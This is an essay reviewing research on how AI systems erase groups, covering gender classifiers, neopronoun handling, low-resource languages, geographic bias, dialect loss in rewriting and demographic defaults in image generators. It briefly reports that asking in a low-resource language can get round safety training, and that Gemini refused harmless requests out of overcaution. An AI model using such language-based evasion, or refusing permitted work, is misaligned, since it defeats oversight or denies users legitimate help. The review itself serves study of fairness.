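Amazon Web Services still offers gender prediction, and its reference page for programmers, *FaceDetail*, lists a predicted gender among the attributes of a face. Another page, *AWSRekognitionGender*, describes the prediction as a choice between male and female based on appearance. Amazon tells customers not to use it to determine anyone's gender identity, and recommends it for overall statistics, such as the percentage of users who are female. This advice protects individuals from some decisions, but the statistics still count no one as nonbinary. They may also count many trans men as women, as Amazon's service did with 134 of the 350 #transman photographs in the 2019 test.

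Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness through Feedback*, find that most gender recognition tools still recognise only two genders. They propose letting people correct the result, as they can when another person misgenders them. This could work in a phone app that shows users how it has classified them. It wouldn't work for the billboards some researchers have imagined that would choose advertisements by the gender of passers-by, who would have no way to correct the result. Quaresmini and Zanotti also acknowledge that some people reject gender labels altogether, so no correction would produce a right answer for them.

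### Pronouns in language models

A language model has no fixed list of genders, so researchers test whether it uses the pronouns a person has asked for. Some nonbinary people use singular "they", and others use neopronouns such as "xe" or "ze". In 2021, Sunipa Dev and colleagues described a cycle in which language technology can erase nonbinary people. Neopronouns are rare in training text, so models learn them badly and tend to write "he" or "she". When people publish the models' text and developers train later models on it, their training data again contains few neopronouns.

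A 2023 test called MISGENDERED measures one part of this cycle. Each item states a person's pronouns in all their grammatical forms, then gives a sentence about the person with a pronoun missing, which the model has to fill in. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on five newer models in July 2025. The table shows accuracy without worked examples in the prompt. For the 2025 models, the first column averages the results for "he" and "she", and the last column averages those for eight neopronouns.

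| Model | He and she | They | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the models tested in 2023 | 76% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 92% | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 94% | 74% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 89% | 64% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 24% | 31% |

The first row overstates the best models' progress. According to Tang and colleagues, ChatGPT already scored around 75% on less common neopronouns in 2023, so the best result rose from there to 98%. The 8% figure reflects weaker models.

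DeepSeek-V3's low scores are probably not a sign of erasure, since it did even worse on "he" and "she". Tang and colleagues suggest that it had less English training data, but a model that writes fluent English can use the word "he". The format of the task may have caused the errors, because a few worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy to 81% on "he" and "she" and 89% on neopronouns. The useful comparison is therefore between pronouns within one model. Qwen-Turbo has a gap of 27 percentage points between neopronouns and "he" or "she", and GPT-4o has none.

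Averages can also hide poor results on particular grammatical forms. Qwen-Turbo filled 91% of the gaps correctly when the pronoun was the subject of the sentence, but only 34% when it was a form like "hers" or "xyrs", so a test that used only subject pronouns would not have shown the problem.

Tang and colleagues added a second test, in which a model reads a sentence such as "Xe cried loudly and often" and chooses whether the person is male, female or nonbinary. By their scoring, GPT-4o was right 99.9% of the time on neopronouns. Qwen-Turbo was right 97.7% of the time when the person had a typically female name, but only 65.7% when the name was typically male, so it sometimes followed the name instead of the pronoun. The scoring assumes that pronouns reveal gender. Some nonbinary people use "he" or "she", and the test marks "nonbinary" wrong for them. It also has no option for "can't tell",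 which would often be the best answer.

The main pronoun test is easier than most real conversations, because the prompt includes the correct pronoun and the model only has to choose the right form. A model might pass the test and still never use the tested pronouns unprompted. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, asked ChatGPT for 40 stories about "a person". ChatGPT used "she" in 22, "he" in 15 and no pronoun in the other three. In stories about "a non-binary person", it used "they" consistently, but the plots often centred on the character's identity, with misgendering as a common obstacle.

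The absence of "they" from the first 40 stories is weak evidence of erasure. Even if one character in 50 should use it, 40 stories would include none about 45% of the time by chance. The stories written on request are more informative, because they show that ChatGPT could use the pronoun but gave nonbinary characters a narrower range of lives. Correct pronouns also don't rule out other harms. Anaelia Ovalle and colleagues reported in 2025 that harms to transgender and nonbinary people can persist after alignment training, which steers a model towards replies people prefer.

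### Languages that a model lacks or serves badly

AI systems tend to handle languages poorly, as they do neopronouns, when they have little text to learn from. Pratik Joshi and colleagues documented in 2020 how unevenly language technology covers the world's languages. The imbalance remains. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that, for models whose training data is public, the data is often at least 90% English, although some powerful recent models use large amounts of both English and Chinese. Researchers still tend to describe their results as findings about language models in general. Biderman and colleagues point to the "Bender Rule", named after the linguist Emily Bender, which says that researchers should always state which languages they studied.

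When developers sort web pages by language, they can lose some of the little text that exists in small languages. If the sorting program doesn't support a language, it discards the pages or assigns them to another language. Even a program that supports the language can fill its collection with text in other languages. Suppose a crawl contains 100 million English pages and 10,000 pages in a small language, and the program mistakes one English page in 1,000 for the small language. It will collect 100,000 English pages along with the 10,000 real ones, so only about 9% of the collection will be in the right language. A page count would make the language look well covered, so an auditor needs a speaker of the language to read a sample.

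The next difficulty is tokenisation, the splitting of text into pieces, called tokens, before the model processes it. Developers usually choose the tokens by how often they occur in a sample of text, so common English words become single tokens, while words in a rarer language break into many fragments. If a sentence needs three times as many tokens in one language as in another, a user who pays by the token pays three times as much, and the model can process only a third as much text at once. Neopronouns often break into fragments for the same reason. However, tokenisation may not explain a gap in accuracy. In the 2026 experiment on African American Language, the gap remained even when models processed the text letter by letter.

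Adding training text may not make a model equally good at every language. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that some languages are harder for models to learn, even with the same training method. They also cite work showing that people can get round a model's safety training by asking in a language with little training data, so poor coverage affects safety as well as convenience.

Measuring these gaps requires a test in each language, and the easiest way to get one is to translate an English test. But a translated test can miss gaps in a model's coverage of local knowledge. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, includes questions on American law. Correct answers to these questions in Swahili show that a model can process the language, but not that it can answer questions about Kenyan or Tanzanian law. Global MMLU, a multilingual version of the test, addresses this problem by separating questions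 that depend on cultural knowledge from those that don't. An auditor can go further by adding questions that speakers of the language write themselves. A model that does well on the translated questions but badly on these recognises the language but leaves out much of what its speakers know.

### Adding labels, removing them, or staying out

Adding a third label for nonbinary people to a face classifier would help very little. Nothing about a face shows that someone is nonbinary, so the software would have to rely on signs such as hair or make-up. It would then treat one way of looking nonbinary as the standard and fail to recognise nonbinary people who look different. Katzman and colleagues call this reifying a group. Their most direct remedy is to remove the labels, but this can erase the group.

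Removing labels also tends to leave the underlying fault in place. After Google Photos tagged Black people as gorillas, Google eventually stopped the app from recognising primates. Biderman and colleagues complain that it still couldn't recognise gorillas more than a decade later. That fix removed a label for an animal, but when developers remove words for people, or for objects that matter to them, the fix harms those people. Katzman and colleagues give the example of the blogging site Tumblr, whose ban on adult content also removed posts from queer communities, much as some filters and guardrails flag harmless mentions of transgender people.

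The case for including labels is strongest when someone depends on the description. Blind users rely on alt text, the written description attached to an image, for information that sighted people get by looking. If the alt text for a photograph of a women's suffrage march mentions only people and a street, a blind reader misses what the photograph is about. Katzman and colleagues say that developers of an alt text tool might reasonably decide that erasing groups is worse than sometimes applying a wrong tag. Microsoft's exception for Seeing AI follows similar reasoning, but the exception doesn't make guesses about a stranger's gender more reliable. Where the people in a photograph have described themselves, a tool can use their words instead of guessing.

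Refusal makes more sense when the output gives someone power over the person described. Keyes found proposals to use gender recognition at the doors of toilets and changing rooms, where the software would alert an operator if someone of the "wrong" gender came in. The operator might demand identification or call the police. A more accurate label for transgender or nonbinary people would make this system better at singling them out. Going unrecognised wouldn't protect them either, because a system with only two labels would also stop people it misclassified. It would be better not to use gender recognition at these doors.

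A social media platform falls between these cases. It may describe images for blind users, but its tags can also expose people to strangers or help advertisers sort them. Katzman and colleagues suggest that its developers might remove some tags to avoid stereotyping or demeaning people. A platform could also keep identity terms in descriptions that users write, but leave them out of the tags it generates and sells access to. This would preserve more information than a general ban, but it depends on users writing descriptions.

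Languages raise a similar conflict, because some Indigenous communities refuse to hand over recordings and texts. There are serious reasons to include their languages. Young people may stop using a language that doesn't work on their phones, and speakers may have to ask for medical or legal information in another language. But many of these communities have lived under governments that suppressed their languages, and they have reason to object if a company collects the language without permission and sells it back to them. Some texts also contain knowledge that a community doesn't share with outsiders. A community can build its own tools or license its data for particular uses, though both take money and skilled staff that a small community may not have. An auditor who finds such a language missing should ask its speakers whether they want it included, and on what terms, before calling the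 gap erasure.

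## Testing who is missing from generated text and images

A chatbot or image generator can answer the same request differently each time, and no single answer has room for everyone. One picture of "a person" has to show somebody of a particular age and skin colour, so it says little about who is missing. A single output can be enough when there is a source text to check it against, or when it gets a fact wrong. Otherwise an investigator needs a pattern across many outputs, which is what the New York workshop participants had in mind when they called repeated defaults erasure. Finding one takes four steps:

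1. Write prompts that don't mention the characteristic being tested, in several wordings.
2. Collect many outputs for each prompt.
3. Record who or what appears in each output, and check a sample by hand if software does the recording.
4. Compare the results with a reference distribution, and say why it is the right one.

The sample has to be large enough that a group's absence is unlikely to be due to chance. If a group ought to appear in 10% of outputs, the chance of getting 29 outputs without it is just under 5%. If it ought to appear in only 1%, it takes 299 outputs to reach the same level of confidence.

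### Which countries a model names

Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, tested countries in this way. They gave ten language models the beginnings of sentences, such as "I live in", and calculated how likely each model was to continue with each of 127 countries. They combined the results for 955 wordings, so that no single phrase decided the outcome. Their reference distribution was each country's share of the English speakers in the 127 countries, and a country counted as erased if:

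share of English speakers ÷ probability the model gives the country > 3

If a country has 6% of the English speakers and the model gives it a probability of 1%, the ratio is 6 and the country counts as erased. In practice, GPT-2 assigned "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Pakistan's ratio is therefore about 36 times Canada's. Even if the model had made Canada ten times too likely, Pakistan would still be over the threshold.

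Of the 127 countries, 105 stayed below the threshold in all ten models, while five (Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda) exceeded it in every model. The justification for the threshold is mathematical, not ethical. Schwöbel and colleagues note that a US guideline on fair hiring would suggest a threshold of 1.25, which could only increase the number of countries that exceed it.

To find the cause, the researchers counted how often each country appears in the Pile, the dataset used to train one of the models, GPT-NeoX. They also calculated an overall erasure score, which adds up the shortfalls of the erased countries and gives more weight to those with more English speakers. GPT-NeoX and the Pile both scored 0.46 when compared with the distribution of English speakers across countries, but GPT-NeoX scored only 0.08 when compared with the Pile. The model was largely reproducing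 the imbalance in its training data, though nobody retrained it on different data to confirm this.

They trained a small GPT-2 model further to reduce its erasure score. The score fell sharply, even on wordings left out of the training, although it fell less when those wordings used new verbs. The model's perplexity on ordinary text rose by about 5%, a small loss of quality. The training changes only how often the model names a country and doesn't add any information about life there.

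Liu and colleagues ask why the reference distribution should be each country's share of English speakers and not, for example, its share of the model's users. They also ask whether the test measures the erasure of Pakistan or of English speakers in Pakistan. Schwöbel and colleagues mention unequal internet access and the danger that generated text will become the next model's training data. Both concerns are plausible, but neither explains why English speakers are the right population. The choice matters because changing only the reference distribution lowers GPT-NeoX's score from 0.46 to 0.08. English-speaker figures are also missing for much of central Africa, so the test leaves out some of the countries most likely to be overlooked.

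### Travel advice and city descriptions

The ten models in that study date from 2019 to 2023 and were built to continue text, but most people now use language models as assistants that answer questions. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) tested a request that people might make of an assistant. They told a model that they liked art, museums, spirituality or one of four other things, and asked which city to visit. In 280 answers, the model never named a city in eight of the world's 22 sub-regions, including Western, Eastern and Central Africa, Central Asia and the Caribbean. Southern European cities appeared in 49% of answers. London was the only Northern European city named, and Paris made up 94% of the mentions of Western Europe. South Asian cities came up mostly in answers about spirituality.

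If the answers were independent, a sub-region with a true rate of 1% would still have about a 6% chance of never appearing. The zeros therefore show that the model rarely recommends these places, but not that it can't. It is also unclear what the shares should be. Travellers may want the most famous museums, and recommending Paris and Polynesia equally often would serve many of them badly. The argument that the answers erase places is stronger within regions, since a traveller who likes architecture has good reasons to visit Northern European cities other than London.

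Qadri and colleagues also tested for what they call simplification, in which only one side of a place appears. They had a model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and crowdworkers marked which of eight themes each description contained. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions most often covered culture were Western, while nine of the ten whose descriptions covered it least often were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten whose descriptions most often covered the economy were also in Africa or Asia. These results repeat an old pattern in Western media, which associate Europe with civilisation and Africa with development problems. That pattern is a clear background condition, which the country test lacked.

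But about 21% of the African descriptions mentioned culture and 20% the economy, so they weren't mainly about economics. The difference is relative to other continents. Liu and colleagues infer that the preferred alternative is to give equal amounts of cultural information about every place. That is reasonable for an encyclopedia entry, but less so for an answer to an investor.

### When a requested edit removes a variety of English

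A writing assistant can remove a group's language from existing text. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) gave five small open models 1,490 emails, news articles and social media posts, mostly in Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English, with some American English for comparison. Each model rewrote every text under three instructions, producing 22,350 outputs. A program then checked whether the rewrites kept expressions from a list of 108, such as "do the needful" (Indian English for "do what is necessary") and the Singaporean particle "lah".

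The headline result, that the models removed 10.26% of these cultural markers, seems far too low. The texts contained only 624 markers, so most had none of them, and the average appears to count those texts as having lost nothing. For the instruction "make this text more professional & grammatically correct", a direct count gives 1,657 markers lost out of a possible 3,120, or 53%. Politeness markers such as "kindly" and "respected sir" disappeared most often (71.5%), and distinctive vocabulary least often (37.1%).

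Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" reduced the average loss by 29%. If the same reduction applies to the direct count, the models still removed about 38% of the markers. Navneet and colleagues also tried forcing the model to copy marked phrases, which cut losses by 47% on 200 texts, but a copied phrase doesn't always keep its meaning. They didn't ask speakers of these varieties to judge the results, and they didn't test the large commercial models that most people use.

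Whether such an edit is erasure depends on what the user asked for. Someone who wants an email adapted for American readers has asked the model to remove "do the needful". Someone who asks only for better grammar hasn't asked it to replace "kindly" with "please", since "kindly" isn't a grammatical error. Requests for "more professional" text are harder to judge. "Respected sir" is professional in many Indian offices, so removing it treats American office style as the only professional one. That repeats a long history of treating Indian English as faulty, and it would be erasure even if the user accepted the edit without noticing. An assistant could avoid much of the problem by asking who will read the text, or by showing changes of dialect separately from corrections.

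### Who appears in generated images

Early image generators had strong defaults for what a person looks like. In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) studied Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 50 images per prompt. They asked 133 crowdworkers to rank pictures of "a person" by how well they matched expectations, and interviewed 14 users about pictures of people of their own nationality or gender. The generator's most typical images were often far from what the crowdworkers expected. In the interviews, women from Britain and Bangladesh saw few or no women among the "persons" from their countries. A Canadian man of Asian descent saw nobody like himself among the Canadians, and a nonbinary participant called the pictures of nonbinary people "women-lite".

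An Indigenous woman from Bangladesh also found no one like herself in 50 pictures of Bangladeshi women, but that sample is too small to show that the generator was at fault. A group that makes up 1% of a population would be missing from 50 pictures about 60% of the time, even if the generator matched the population exactly. Her disappointment is evidence of how absence feels, but testing whether the generator caused the absence would take several hundred pictures and someone able to recognise members of her community.

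Newer generators still have defaults. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, made 3,200 images with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using four prompts that specified nothing except a photorealistic human. Software labelled 95.9% of the people in Google's images and 96.9% of those in OpenAI's as white. None of Google's 1,600 images showed anyone labelled Black. The two systems had opposite defaults for gender:

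| Prompt | Labelled women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | Labelled women, GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

An auditor who pooled the results from the two systems would find 61.5% women, and one who tested OpenAI's system only with the word "someone" would conclude that it favoured women. Auditors therefore need to count results separately for each system and each wording.

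The labels behind these percentages are uncertain. The software had no label for nonbinary people. Google's images had a wider range of skin tones than OpenAI's, but the software labelled nearly everyone in both sets white. Some of those people might look Latino or Middle Eastern to a human viewer. Even so, mislabelling would have to be very common to account for a figure of 96%. Both companies have since released newer image generators, which may have different defaults.

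*Exposing Blindspots* (2025), an audit of five image generators and six countries, reports that the generators defaulted to scenes that looked American and modern when prompts named no country.

Image generators usually depict disability with a wheelchair. In *Disability Representations*, Tevissen (2024) found that several popular generators mostly showed disabled people as old, sad and in manual wheelchairs. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) made 100 images for each of four prompts with two older systems, Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3. Pictures of "a person with a disability" resembled those of people with mobility impairments more than those of blind or deaf people, especially in Stable Diffusion XL. The similarity measure is only a rough guide because it also responds to backgrounds and lighting. The test left out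 conditions with no visible sign, for which it is hard to define what a better image would show. A faithful portrait of someone with chronic pain may look like any other portrait, so an auditor who counts only visible signs would record that person as missing.

### When a group appears only as a stereotype

Naming a group in the prompt usually makes it appear, but often in a narrow form. Part of the cause lies outside the image model, because many commercial systems first use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt, usually without showing the new version. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. They requested 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room", first with no country named and then for 31 combinations of country or region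 and language.

Rewritten prompts for the United States stayed closest to those that named no country. For non-Western countries, the rewriting added many more cultural details. Some extra detail is reasonable, since a living room in Kenya should differ from one in Canada, but the rewriting used the same small, stereotyped vocabulary for unrelated scenes.

To test whether the rewriting affects the images, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts to two image models that don't rewrite prompts. The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped images. This test covered only four English-speaking contexts, including India, and only GPT Image 1.5's rewriting, so it shows that rewriting can make images more stereotyped but not how large the effect is elsewhere.

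Image generators can avoid stereotypes. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) analysed 960 generated images of people from different countries doing ordinary things, such as hiking or buying groceries. It found that an Indian image generator, Kalaido.ai, could show Indians doing such things without making them look exotic. Groups disagree about what harms them. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Ugandan evaluators worried that stereotyped pictures would deter tourists, while Swiss evaluators thought idealised ones helped tourism.

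A group can also appear regularly and still get worse treatment, which a count of who appears would miss. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) audited 27 generators, including GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8, with prompts that named 14 racial, ethnic and national groups. Three programs trained to predict attractiveness ratings all gave Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian faces the lowest scores. The programs may reproduce the prejudices of the people whose ratings trained them, but that can't be the whole explanation, because one of them scored white faces 0.23 standard deviations above Black faces in real photographs and 0.61 above them in generated pictures.

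### Adding people back

The simplest repair is to add words about diversity to the prompt, but this can overcorrect. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) compared repairs on an older Stable Diffusion model, using 30 occupations and three groups of skin tones. Their error score is zero when each group appears in a third of the images and 0.67 when one group appears in all of them.

| Repair | Average error |
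|---|---|
| None | 0.129 |
| EntiGen (varies the wording of the prompt) | 0.378 |
| ITI-GEN (learns from reference photographs) | 0.335 |
| Fair Diffusion (steers the image as it forms) | 0.086 |
| Separate prompts for each group, in fixed numbers | 0.030 |

EntiGen and ITI-GEN did worse than no repair. With EntiGen, at least three quarters of the images in every class of occupation showed dark skin. Nizam and Davis explain that captions in training data often mention dark skin but seldom light skin, so asking for dark skin has a strong effect and asking for light skin has little. Their own method, which makes a fixed number of images from prompts such as "a doctor with dark skin", worked best. But it controls only the prompts, so someone still has to count the results. They didn't check whether the added words also changed people's clothes or surroundings, which could reintroduce stereotypes.

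In February 2024, three weeks after Google's Gemini chatbot gained a feature for making images of people, users found that it added diversity to historical subjects where it was inaccurate. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) describes images of racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era and non-white Founding Fathers of the United States. Google paused the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a Google senior vice president called some of the images "inaccurate or even offensive". Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports Google's explanation that its efforts to show a range of people had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

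Generated pictures that add diversity to historical groups can themselves be a form of erasure, because they can hide a history of exclusion. A picture of a Black or Asian founder hides the fact that only white men held that power, and a picture of a diverse Nazi army hides the regime's racism. These pictures can be compared with the historical record, but a request for "a doctor" has no such record to compare with.

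*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested how diversity prompts affect the accuracy of images of historical events. Two kinds of diversity prompt lowered accuracy about the participants' race and gender by 11% on average. The paper proposes looking up who took part and adding that to the prompt, which improved accuracy about which racial groups were present by over 22% compared with diversity prompts alone. The lookup depends on good records, and records may omit people whom earlier historians ignored.

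### Choosing the reference distribution

Auditors and developers can use the historical record to determine most of what an image of a named historical event should show, but for prompts such as "a person" or "a doctor" they have to choose population shares, equal shares or the user's own preference as the standard.

Anyone can check population shares, and they suit outputs that people will take as information about the world. But there are many populations to choose from: pictures of doctors could match the world's doctors, those in the user's country, or the population that doctors serve. Matching the makeup of an occupation also reproduces the effects of whatever kept people out of it. Engelmann and Susser discuss an earlier finding that image searches for "doctor" mostly showed men, which was roughly accurate at the time but could still discourage women. Matching population shares also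 leaves small groups almost invisible. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed an Indian man from a city who accepted that most pictures of Indians would be rural but still expected one or two in 50 to look like him.

When generated images show each group in equal shares, small groups are easy to see and no occupation appears to belong to one group. But the shares depend on the list of categories. If the list has five racial groups, one of them Asian, a fifth of the people shown will be Asian. If it splits Asian into South Asian and East Asian, that rises to a third. A group missing from the list gets no share. Equal shares may also lead a viewer to conclude wrongly that an unequal profession has become equal.

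Nizam and Davis prefer to let users choose the target, record it and measure how closely the images match it. A teacher in Lagos and an advertiser in Oslo could then each get what they need without accepting a company's idea of a normal person. But a user could choose to exclude a group, and many people who want one quick picture won't answer a question about demographics, so the developer still has to set a default for them. A sensible default would show a wide range of people when the prompt doesn't specify who they are, and follow the evidence when the prompt names a real event or place.

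An auditor doesn't always need to settle which reference is best. White people are a minority of the world's population and far less than 96% of the population of the United States, so the defaults that Balestrio found overrepresent them relative to world shares, American shares and equal shares. But the country scores of GPT-NeoX look severe against one reference and mild against another. Auditors should therefore report results against at least two defensible references, and readers should trust a finding of erasure more when it holds under all of them.
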